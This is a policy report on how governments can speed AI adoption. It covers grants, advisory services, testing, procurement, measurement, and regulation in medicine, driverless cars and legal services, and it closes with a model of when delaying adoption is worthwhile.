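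The Commission also wants firms to build on European products, and it supports European frontier models. GMF's *The EU's Adoption Bet* observes that reducing dependence on foreign technology remains a key theme. A manufacturer that gets better results from an American model might therefore have to choose between the strategy's two aims. The insurance argument can justify some preference for European suppliers, but that preference will slow adoption if their products are much worse.

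The Commission left the choice of progress indicators to a new AI Observatory. In the Commission's baseline, 13.5 percent of businesses used AI, as did 12.6 percent of small and medium-sized ones. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, 42 percent of small and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management includes digital scheduling and performance-monitoring systems that may not use AI, so the difference between 12.6 and 42 percent doesn't show that AI use has tripled. Most of the firms using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

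*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, found that AI adoption rose on average between 2021 and 2025, and that small and medium-sized firms were behind large ones in every country studied. Adoption was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. This association supports the EU's emphasis on use, but more productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI.

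Better models alone may do little for firms that lag behind. Yang Chao, a researcher at a Chinese government think tank, told China Daily that the limits of large models are not the main obstacle in manufacturing. Factories need suitable data and very reliable systems, their production lines differ, and many projects cost too much to repeat at scale.

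## Helping firms and public bodies adopt AI

A government that wants AI to spread faster can advise firms, pay part of their costs, test products for them or buy AI for its own offices. All of this costs money, and firms already have a good reason to adopt profitable tools. Help is therefore worthwhile only if something stops firms from adopting profitable AI, or if adoption also benefits other people.

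### Why firms may adopt too little

Many firms can't tell which AI products would work for them. A buyer may need months of use to learn whether an AI system handles invoices reliably. Singapore's grants for small firms mainly address two problems, search costs and a lack of finance, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023). Brookings' *Gone digital* adds that newer technologies depend more on know-how that is hard to write down, which makes it harder for lagging firms to catch up.

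Firms deciding whether to adopt AI also ignore the benefit to others who could learn from them. Suppose a furniture maker could adapt an AI system to plan its production for $50,000, but would save only $45,000, so it would not go ahead. If its neighbours could copy the method and save another $20,000 between them, the project would be worthwhile overall, and a grant of just over $5,000 would make it profitable for the furniture maker. The case for such grants weakens as more firms adopt, because later adopters have less to teach. It also depends on other firms finding out about the method, so a government could reasonably require recipients to publish what they learned.

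Fixed costs are hardest for small firms to recover. If a $30,000 project cuts office costs by 10 percent, a firm with office costs of $1 million a year recovers the cost in under four months, but a firm with office costs of $50,000 a year needs six years. This alone doesn't justify a subsidy, because the $30,000 is a real cost whoever pays it. Help makes more sense if it spreads the cost, for example by adapting one system for a thousand dental practices. It can also make sense if banks refuse to lend for sound projects because software and training are poor collateral.

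Managers of small firms are also short of time, which software discounts do little to fix. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that owners find it hard to step away from the business even for free or cheap training, because they are "firefighting day to day".

In some cases no subsidy is justified, because the firm is about to adopt AI anyway or is right to wait. Suppose an AI system costs $50,000 now, will cost $10,000 in a year and would save the firm $20,000 a year. By waiting a year, the firm loses $20,000 in savings but pays $40,000 less for the system. Unless other firms would learn a lot from its experience, a grant that persuaded it to buy now would waste $20,000. Subsidies also achieve little where a rule forbids the intended use.

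The main kinds of help address different obstacles:

| Kind of help | Who pays | What it provides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory service | Government, often with client fees | Diagnosis and help with changes | Lack of know-how |
| Grant or voucher | Government and the firm, often half each | A lower price | Cost and lack of finance |
| Tax relief | Government, through lost revenue | A smaller tax bill | Cost |
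| Shared testing | Government or an industry body | Evidence of how products perform | Difficulty of judging products |
| Public purchasing | The public body that buys | Revenue and a first customer for the supplier | Suppliers' lack of a track record |

### Advice

Advisory services for firms are often called extension services, after the programmes that taught farmers new methods. The best evidence that advice can raise productivity comes from a randomised experiment in India, *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013). It covered 28 plants at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent about 15 days examining each plant. At 11 of the firms, they then spent about 15 days a month for four more months helping to introduce standard practices such as recording defects and controlling stock.

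Productivity at those 11 firms' plants rose by 16.6 percent within a year, and the researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. The researchers tentatively concluded that the owners hadn't made these changes earlier because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and others doubted the practices would be profitable.

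The experiment concerned management rather than AI, and 17 firms are too few to give a precise estimate. The advice was also intensive, at about 75 days per plant, and the firms were large, with about 270 employees. A website or a two-hour workshop would probably produce smaller gains.

The US Manufacturing Extension Partnership gives lighter help to far more firms. Its centres, which operate in every state, assess manufacturers' problems, work on particular projects and train staff. The federal government pays about a third of the budget, and the centres raise the rest from states, client fees and other sources. *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance* (Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues, 2017) puts the total budget at about $300 million a year and the number of clients at 7,000 to 8,000, or about $40,000 per client.

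Lipscomb and colleagues used census records to compare about 7,500 client plants with other plants. Between 2002 and 2007, value added per worker grew 1.0 percent more at client plants, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Client plants with fewer than 20 workers gained about 3 percent, while those with 100 to 499 workers did 6 to 7 percent worse than similar plants without help. Client plants were also more likely to survive.

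These results are hard to interpret because plants choose whether to seek help, and those in trouble may be more likely to ask. The researchers tried several statistical corrections for this, but none worked in every period. They could also match only a fifth of the programme's clients to census records, so some plants in the comparison group had probably received help, which would hide part of any benefit.

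A small effect could still be worth the money. A plant with 40 workers who each add $100,000 of value a year produces $4 million. If advice raised that by 1 percent, the gain would be $40,000 a year, about what a year of help costs. Studies of this kind can easily miss an effect of that size.

### Vouchers and grants

Britain's Help to Grow: Digital shows how a voucher scheme can fail. The government set aside £296 million to help 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2025. Each voucher paid half the cost of approved software for a year, up to £5,000. The scheme opened in January 2022 and closed to applications 13 months later. By then firms had redeemed 830 vouchers, worth £823,505 in total, according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023).

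Many firms had never heard of the scheme. At first it offered only accounting software and customer databases, and it later added online shop software. Fear of fraud after the pandemic made officials cautious about which products and suppliers to accept. Firms with fewer than five employees could not apply for the first six months, though they later redeemed almost half of the vouchers. The plan included one-to-one advice, but the scheme closed before the advice began.

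Price may not have been the main obstacle for some users. The average voucher for accounting software was worth only £58. Many participating firms already knew what they wanted, although the scheme was meant for firms that didn't. RSM UK Consulting recommended making personal advice a core part of any future scheme.

Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant had a similar design but reached many more firms. The government paid up to 70 percent of the price of digital products on an approved list, and up to 80 percent during the pandemic. In 2020 alone, 9,545 firms in the ministry's data received the grant for the first time. The ministry compared recipients with other firms from 2017 to 2020 and found that an average grant raised value added per worker by 3.0 percent and revenue by 2.2 percent. The gain in value added per worker was 6.4 percent for the smallest firms. It was 4.0 percent for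 products made for a particular industry, such as digital ordering for restaurants, and 2.4 percent for general office software.

The method allows for lasting differences between firms, such as the quality of their managers, but not for changes that happen at the same time as the grant. A firm with a new plan for growth might apply for a grant and then grow mainly because of the plan. The study also left out firms that seemed to have closed, which could make the grants look more effective than they were. The more recent *Impact Evaluation of Enterprise Singapore's Enterprise Development Grant* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, estimates that a grant paying up to half the cost of larger projects raised revenue by 1.9 percent a year and value added by 1.6 percent.

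South Korea's smart-factory programme pays up to half the cost of equipment and software that monitor or control production, and 19 regional centres help firms plan projects and find suppliers. In some projects a large company also contributes. When LG Electronics developed an automatic welding system with one of its suppliers, LG and the government each paid 30 percent of the cost and the supplier paid 40 percent. *Korea's Smart Manufacturing Innovation Initiative* (OECD) reports that by 2023 the programme had reached 23,784 firms, or about 15 percent of those eligible.

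The measured benefits depend heavily on who measured them. In the programme's own evaluation of 7,052 firms, participants reported an average productivity gain of 29 percent. The Korea Development Institute, a government-funded research body, compared adopters with other firms between 2015 and 2017. It found faster production and fewer defects, but only limited effects on the productivity or profits of the whole firm. Two years may have been too short for larger effects to appear. In *Smart Policies for Smart Factories*, Kim, Chung and Lee, two of whom are researchers at the institute, argue that the technology needs suitable management and organisation to work well.

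Studies of Korean firms' sales also disagree. *Evaluating the Economic Impact of Smart Factory Policies* (2025) matched subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones and found the subsidised firms' sales grew faster. It cites an earlier matched study of smart-factory adopters that found no significant effect on sales. The newer result is only moderate evidence that the subsidy worked, because matching can make the two groups alike in size, age and industry, but not in ambition.

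### The cost of each additional adopter

A scheme's cost per recipient makes it look cheaper than it is, because some recipients would have adopted without help. Suppose a government gives 1,000 firms $5,000 each, and 600 of them would have adopted AI anyway. The scheme costs $5 million and produces 400 additional adopters, so each one costs $12,500. In general,

cost per additional adopter = (grant + running cost per recipient) / (1 − share who would have adopted anyway).

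The figure rises to $15,000 if running the scheme costs another $1,000 per recipient, and then to $60,000 if 900 of the 1,000 firms would have adopted AI anyway.

The other 600 firms can spend the money they receive on something else, so it is not a complete loss to the country. But the government has to raise that money through taxes or give up another use for it.

The British evaluation gives two rough estimates of the share who would have adopted anyway. In interviews, researchers asked 17 voucher users, and six said they would have bought the software without the voucher. In a survey with 106 responses, 75 percent said they would not have bought it without one. With an average voucher of £992, these answers imply a cost of about £1,300 to £1,500 per additional adopter, before running costs. Because take-up was low, running costs could raise this figure substantially. If the website, marketing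 and staff had cost £5 million, for example, each additional adopter would have cost about £10,000.

People are not very good at saying what they would have done without a grant, so awarding grants by lottery gives better evidence of their effect. If 2,000 eligible firms apply for 1,000 grants, the government can choose the winners at random and check both groups a year later. If all 1,000 winners and 600 of the losers have adopted AI, the grants produced 400 additional adopters. The comparison also shows whether the winners became more productive.

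AI use is already rising quickly, so many of the 400 additional adopters would probably have started a year or two later without the grant. If the grant brought adoption forward by two years on average, the scheme paid $6,250 for each of 800 extra firm-years of use. Grants for ordinary chatbots will therefore become worse value as more firms buy them without help. Funding for difficult uses, such as controlling a production line, may bring adoption forward by much longer.

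### Tax relief, shared testing and public purchasing

Tax relief is easier to run than a grant scheme because firms claim it on returns they already file. It also lets them choose any product. RSM UK Consulting cited these as reasons to explore tax relief after the British vouchers failed. However, the relief also goes to firms that would have bought the software anyway, and a firm without profits gains nothing immediately unless the government pays the relief in cash.

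The effect of faster tax deductions depends on how quickly firms can already deduct their costs. Suppose a firm pays 25 percent tax on profits and buys software for $100,000. Deducting the whole cost at once, instead of over five years, saves the same $25,000 in tax but sooner. With an interest rate of 8 percent, this is worth about $3,400. Firms can usually deduct the full cost of a monthly AI subscription or staff time spent on training in the same year, so faster deductions would change nothing. To reduce these costs through the tax system, a government would have to offer an extra deduction or a tax credit. For example, a 20 percent credit on $10,000 of training would save the firm $2,000.

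Shared testing can save more money than a discount, because many buyers need the same information. If 100 hospitals each spend $200,000 testing the same AI system, they spend $20 million in total. If they instead ran a joint trial for $2 million and each spent $30,000 on its own check, they would spend $5 million.

Approved lists are a simpler form of this. Korea's online platform shows firms the past projects of about 2,400 registered suppliers, and Singapore's list may be part of why its grants succeeded. Britain also vetted products, which left firms with only three accounting suppliers to choose from. AI products change often, so a tester would have to repeat the important tests after each large update to keep firms from relying on outdated results.

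Governments can also help by buying AI early. A supplier of AI for processing permits may be unable to finance development until it has a customer, and other cities may not buy until one city has tried it. The first city takes the largest risk, so there is a case for national funds to pay part of its costs if it publishes the results. Without that condition, other buyers learn little from the purchase. Contracts reserved for small or domestic suppliers are riskier, because they can keep weak firms in business without improving them.

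Public bodies have their own reasons to adopt AI slowly. A tax office has no competitors, and if AI saves it $1 million, the finance ministry may cut its next budget by $1 million. Letting the office keep half of the savings for a few years might speed adoption more than a grant would. Small towns could also buy AI through a shared contract, so that each town doesn't have to write its own specification and check the supplier's security.

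### Programmes designed for AI

Few AI-specific programmes have measured results yet, and the best evidence comes from an experiment with start-ups. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 fast-growing start-ups in a three-month online training programme (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*). Researchers randomly chose some of them to receive information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the other start-ups, those firms found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, although their demand for outside investment was 39.5 percent lower.

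Gains varied widely and were greatest among the most successful tenth of firms. Average revenue would rise 1.9-fold even if nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth multiplied its revenue by ten. Established firms might also gain less than start-ups. Still, the experiment suggests that finding good uses for AI is a serious obstacle even for firms keen on technology, and that examples from other firms can help at little cost. A government could test the same approach with hotels or machine shops.

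Goel and Pearl of CSIS propose a form of extension service for AI in the United States. Universities would set up "AI Adoption Accelerators" to train young people, with or without degrees, and place them in nearby firms to carry out AI projects. The federal government would pay participating universities more towards the overhead costs of their research instead of creating a new grant. Trainees could do some of the work that managers don't have time for. But they may not know enough about a factory to reorganise it, so the scheme would probably work best with an experienced adviser on each project.

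Some firms may need help with more basic technology first. *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, finds that firms that use AI usually also have tools such as business software, data analysis and cybersecurity. The ministry concludes that AI builds on these tools. This is plausible, but the ministry analysed which technologies firms had in 2024, not the order in which they adopted them. A firm that still keeps its orders on paper may benefit more from a grant for ordinary software than from one for AI.

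The same study found that revenue and employment rose after firms began using AI, but productivity and profits did not rise significantly within four years. It identified AI users from job advertisements up to 2024, so it missed firms that only bought AI products and captured little use of recent models. Even so, a government that judges an AI programme by productivity after one year may well end it too early.

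### Measuring use that matters

Programmes often count adopters because it is easy to do, and several national strategies set targets for the number of adopters. Suppose one programme gets 1,000 firms to use AI for 1 percent of the work it could help with, while another gets 100 similar firms to use it for 40 percent. The second programme produces four times as much AI use with a tenth as many adopters.

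The number of times people use AI is a poor measure of adoption if they have a reason to inflate it. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short. Another 40 percent of the staff tried it within two months, but 31 percent of queries under this rule were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Among those who used the assistant, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries.

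The company later halved the requirement, and its branches made the change at different times, which let the researchers compare them. Employees sent 30 percent fewer queries, and repeated or irrelevant ones accounted for about 90 percent of the fall. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. The timing of the change was not random, but sales at the branches had followed similar trends beforehand, so the lower target probably helped. The original rule may still have been useful for getting people to try the assistant, but it was a poor measure of progress because employees could meet it with repeated or irrelevant queries.

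Adopter counts also miss growth in use within firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI business accounts, found that use grew both because more firms signed up and because existing customers used ChatGPT more. Firms differed widely in how quickly and broadly they adopted it.

Official indicators can have the opposite problem of describing benefits that haven't happened yet. *Oral reply to PQ on outcome indicators for grants*, from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, lists "committed" value added and "projected" skilled jobs among the figures the country publishes each year. These figures show what firms promised or expected, so Singapore's separate impact studies are more informative.

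A better approach is to follow particular uses of AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) proposes measuring AI by application instead of by firm, since many earlier studies combine very different uses or don't separate firms that buy AI from those that develop it. A programme that gives a firm a grant to automate invoices could record how many invoices the firm handles with AI and what each one costs, including the time people spend checking. If the firm handles 6,000 invoices a year with AI and the cost falls from $5 to $3 each, it saves $12,000 a year. The programme should check again a year after the subsidy ends, because some firms will stop using the AI when they have to pay the full price. It should compare the results with those of firms that applied but lost the lottery.

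## Changing regulation, and when delay is worth its cost

A grant doesn't help a firm that can't legally use the AI it wants. Changing the rule that prohibits that use may cost the government little and do more than a subsidy would. But many rules exist to prevent harm, so the government has to weigh the benefit of faster use against the harm the rule prevents.

### How rules delay use

| Rule | How it delays AI | What it protects |
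|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Developers must show that a product is safe before they sell it | Buyers who can't judge safety themselves |
| Occupational licensing | Only a licensed person may do the work | Clients of incompetent practitioners |
| Unclear liability | Firms can't tell who will pay for a mistake | Nobody in particular |
| Data rules | Firms can't freely use or share the records they need | Privacy |
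| Public procurement | Public bodies must follow long purchasing procedures | Taxpayers, from waste and corruption |

Prior approval suits AI badly because the product keeps changing. At METR's estimated pace of progress, a model that has spent nine months in review can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model can. Since 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get a plan for future updates approved in advance. This helps with updates the maker can predict, such as retraining on new scans, but less with a switch to a different model.

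Data rules can delay testing as well as use, because hospitals can test a system together only if privacy law lets them pool their results.

Agencies may also be slow to change a rule that no longer makes sense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes "ossification", in which rulemaking requires so many procedures that agencies cannot or will not update their rules.

Doubt about liability can keep a firm from adopting AI even when the likely cost is modest. Suppose AI would save a clinic $50,000 a year and its mistakes would cost $20,000 a year on average. The clinic would gain even if it paid for every mistake. But if a court might also find its doctors negligent simply for relying on AI, insurers may refuse to cover them and the clinic may wait. The clinic might go ahead if a law clearly made it liable only for the AI's mistakes.

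Hospitals' and doctors' associations are lobbying for developers to be held liable instead, arguing that a tool's maker is best able to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That seems right for faults in the model. But a hospital controls which patients the tool is used for and whether staff follow the instructions, so it should probably keep some responsibility.

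### Rules that speed use

In slides based on his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan points out that regulation can spur diffusion as well as inhibit it. The American law on electronic signatures, passed in 2000, is an example. Many older laws required a written document and a signature, and businesses could not be sure that courts everywhere would accept electronic ones. The new law barred courts from rejecting a contract or signature solely because it was electronic. It did not require anyone to use electronic signatures, and it excluded some documents, such as wills.

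Lawmakers could do something similar for AI by settling, for example, when an automated check counts as the "review" that an existing rule requires. Congress could settle whether an electronic signature is valid by passing a law, because validity is a matter of convention. But when the doubt is about safety, such as whether a diagnostic system is accurate, somebody has to collect evidence.

### Medicine

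AI can now diagnose difficult simulated cases much better than individual doctors can. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose what to ask the patient, order tests and revise their working diagnosis as results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The doctor or AI being tested starts with a short summary, and a separate model that holds the full case reveals a finding only when asked for it (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025, an earlier version of the study).

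EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system identified the correct disease in 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors identified it in 36 percent when they had textbooks and online references and in 22 percent when they did not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent. A cheaper version scored 81 percent on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

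These impressive scores don't show that the system is ready for patients. The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally call in specialists for such cases. Every published case also has a disease to find, so the scores don't measure how often the system raises false alarms. That matters because most people with a headache, for example, have nothing seriously wrong. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease. A system that detects it 80 percent of the time finds eight of them. If it also wrongly suspects the disease in 2 percent of the others, it sends about 200 people who don't have it for further tests.

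The simulation also did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. EconoTimes reports no start date. Even a good result would show mainly that the system assesses real patients well, and a further trial would be needed to test whether using it improves their health.

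In the United States, developers generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that diagnoses disease, and state laws reserve much medical work for licensed professionals. A system with FDA permission could therefore still need a doctor's signature. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

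On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It suggests judging a device's risk on separate scales for how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. It also considers testing a device's competence roughly as medical authorities assess doctors, an idea that Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. Developers would combine benchmark results with evidence from clinical use.

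The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, worries that a small difference in position could mean a large difference in requirements. If a device just above a line needed a $10 million trial and one just below it needed only a $100,000 test, developers would design products to fall below it, whether or not this made them safer. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, to a general judgement of competence, and it points out that sending too many people to hospital also does harm.

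One of its more useful requests is for guidance on "shadow mode", in which a system assesses real patients but doctors don't see its answers. Shadow mode would provide much of the evidence that simulated cases can't, at almost no risk to patients.

None of this has changed the rules yet. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper contains 26 questions, is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it suggests. Ideas for monitoring devices after sale may need new legislation. The agency has received more than 500 comments, which offer competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

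#### Clinical trials

Even if AI finds new drugs quickly, they still have to go through trials, and much of that delay comes from enrolling patients and tracking their outcomes rather than from paperwork. A trial of 1,000 patients takes 25 months to fill at 20 hospitals that each enrol two patients a month, but ten months at 50 hospitals. Simpler contracts and shared ethics reviews could bring in those extra hospitals sooner. But if the trial measures survival after three years, it still has to follow patients for that long.

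Regulators can accept an earlier sign of success instead. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on evidence such as shrinking tumours, and required companies to confirm the benefit later. Patients get good drugs sooner, but some also get drugs that shrink tumours without prolonging life. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents wider use of "in-silico" testing, which simulates a drug's effects on a computer. Simulation could probably help companies choose doses and drop bad candidates early. Replacing trials would be much harder, because researchers need trial results to check whether the simulations are right.

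### Self-driving cars

In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. The advantage is large, although Waymo's own researchers made the comparison and the exact figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare.

In the United States, states decide whether a car may drive itself, while federal standards govern how manufacturers build it. California requires one permit to run cars without a driver and another to charge passengers. Federal standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a vehicle without a steering wheel needs an exemption. In 2025, each manufacturer could get exemptions for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. A bill that the House passed in 2017 would have raised the limit to as many as 100,000, but it stalled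 in the Senate. State permission matters more for companies that fit their equipment to ordinary cars, because the federal limit doesn't affect them.

These rules protect pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to share the road with the new cars. But safety evidence comes mostly from driving. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that its cars have a lower death rate, a company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving 60,000 miles a year each would take about 42 years to cover that distance, and 5,000 cars would take ten months. A regulator that insists on this proof before allowing a large fleet could wait decades for it. Narayanan argues more generally in his slides that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation.

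Delay can also cause deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving, with 80 percent fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 3,200 lives a year. Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of putting the status quo ahead of progress.

A faulty update could affect every car in a fleet at once, a risk that human drivers don't pose. But companies and regulators can take a fleet off the road quickly. After a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within the month. A permit that lets a fleet grow as its safety record improves, and that the state can withdraw quickly, seems better than a fixed limit on fleet size or no limit.

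### Legal advice

Narayanan's slides divide legal uses of AI into processing information, such as summarising and searching documents, and work that needs judgement, such as developing an argument. AI is much more dependable at processing information. AI models have passed the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

A lawyer who checks the results may use AI for either kind of work. Using AI without a lawyer is limited by the ban on practising law without a licence, which every American state has in some form. A program can generally explain how eviction works, but it might be practising law if it tells a particular tenant what to file. The boundary varies by state and is often unclear. The ban protects people who can't tell good advice from bad, courts that would have to deal with bad filings, and lawyers' incomes.

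How much a ban on a legal program protects clients depends on what they would do without the program. Suppose a lawyer would charge $1,500 to answer an eviction claim and a program would charge $20. The program may be a risky substitute for tenants who can afford the lawyer, but those who can't often file no answer. If 40 in 100 tenants without help miss the deadline, and only five in 100 who use the program make an equally serious mistake, banning it leaves tenants who can't afford a lawyer worse off.

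States could therefore allow AI advice for defined, fairly simple matters, provided companies carry insurance and report their error rates. Utah's Supreme Court began something similar in 2020, letting approved companies offer legal services through software and nonlawyers. Courts might still become a bottleneck. If AI lets both sides in a dispute file ten times as many pages, the judge has more to read, perhaps without either side being better off.

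### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product on real customers, usually in these steps:

1. The firm applies and explains which rule stands in its way.
2. The regulator decides whether the product is new, could benefit customers and really needs the test.
3. They agree on which rules to relax, how many customers may take part and who pays if something goes wrong.
4. The firm runs the test, often for about six months, and reports problems.
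5. The regulator grants normal permission, asks for changes or ends the test. It may also change the rule for everyone.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared firms that entered it with firms that had not. Entering increased the capital a firm raised by 15 percent and its chance of raising any by 50 percent. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive.

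However, funding reflects investors' confidence rather than customers' benefit. The regulator also chose the firms, and investors may have treated its choice as a mark of quality. If so, expanding the sandbox would weaken the effect, because admission would be weaker evidence of a firm's quality. The sandbox was also small, with 146 applications and 41 firms testing a product in its first year. A scheme this small helps the rest of an industry mainly if the regulator uses the results to change general rules.

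The most contested American AI sandbox is in Utah, the first state to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. Patients use an online chatbot from the company Doctronic. Under terms the state announced in January 2026, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

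Even if 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 100,000 renewals a month, that rate would mean about 1,200 mistakes a month. Many would be harmless, since these patients are already taking the medicine, but 250 cases are too few to detect rare, dangerous errors. Continuing to check a random sample would help find them.

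The state's medical board wants the pilot stopped. Its members are mostly doctors, who understand the risks but also belong to the profession that the chatbot could replace. Utah's legal position may be fragile too. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that both state and federal law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own law, so the pilot depends on the FDA not intervening. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to, but the next commissioner could reverse that position, so a company might hesitate to build a national business on it.

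American efforts at wider deregulation have left similar doubts. A bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply until a court or Congress acts. In the short run, the order may increase uncertainty.

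The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. Firms in a sandbox that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay would spare firms from guessing what the standards will require, but a hospital that was waiting for them before buying AI may wait longer.

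### What waiting is worth

Sandboxes and trials delay wide use to gather information. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how large the harm could be and whether people could undo it.

Suppose a use of AI is worth 10 a year for ten years but has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. A one-year trial would show whether it is harmful without causing any harm, but nobody would get the first year's benefit. In one case, the harm amounts to 400, and nobody can reverse it or withdraw the AI. In the other, it amounts to 20, and people can stop using the AI after the first year.

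| | Adopt now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm of 400 | 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 20 | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |
| Harm of 20, use can stop | 10 + 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 20 = 78 | 0.8 × 90 = 72 |

If the harm is irreversible, the trial is clearly better, and it stays better unless the chance of harm is below about 3 percent. If people can stop using the technology, adopting now is better, because the first year of use provides the same information as the trial and its benefits outweigh the risk of harm.

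The trial would still be worth 41 if it detected the irreversible harm only half the time. Adopting now would be the better choice only if the trial missed the harm more than five times in six, or if it lasted more than seven and a half years. But each additional year reduces the trial's value by 8, so an agency that takes five years to do a one-year trial wastes 32, close to half of what the trial was worth. Making reviews faster can therefore be valuable even where abolishing them would be a mistake.

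### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a "disaster" eventually reveals harm in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm students.

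As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. If μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous and λ is the rate at which a danger would show itself, the odds μ/(1 − μ) shrink at the rate λ. If the new technology is equally suited to every sector, a sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the output that the old and new technologies would produce, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The left side is today's gain from switching. On the right, μ × λ is the chance that a disaster happens now, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the sector's loss in that case, which is all future output from the old technology plus the harm in excess of the new technology's output. δ is the harm as a multiple of the sector's output, and ρ is the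 rate at which people discount the future.

In the paper's numerical example, the chance of danger starts at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A danger would take 20 years to appear on average, half of the sectors couldn't switch back, and the harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Putting these values into the formula gives the path of adoption up to that point.

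| Years from now | Share of sectors that should have adopted, growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

When a technology's harm is larger than its output, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the harm grows with the technology's abilities. Second, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefit comes far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it. Where the harm is smaller than output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

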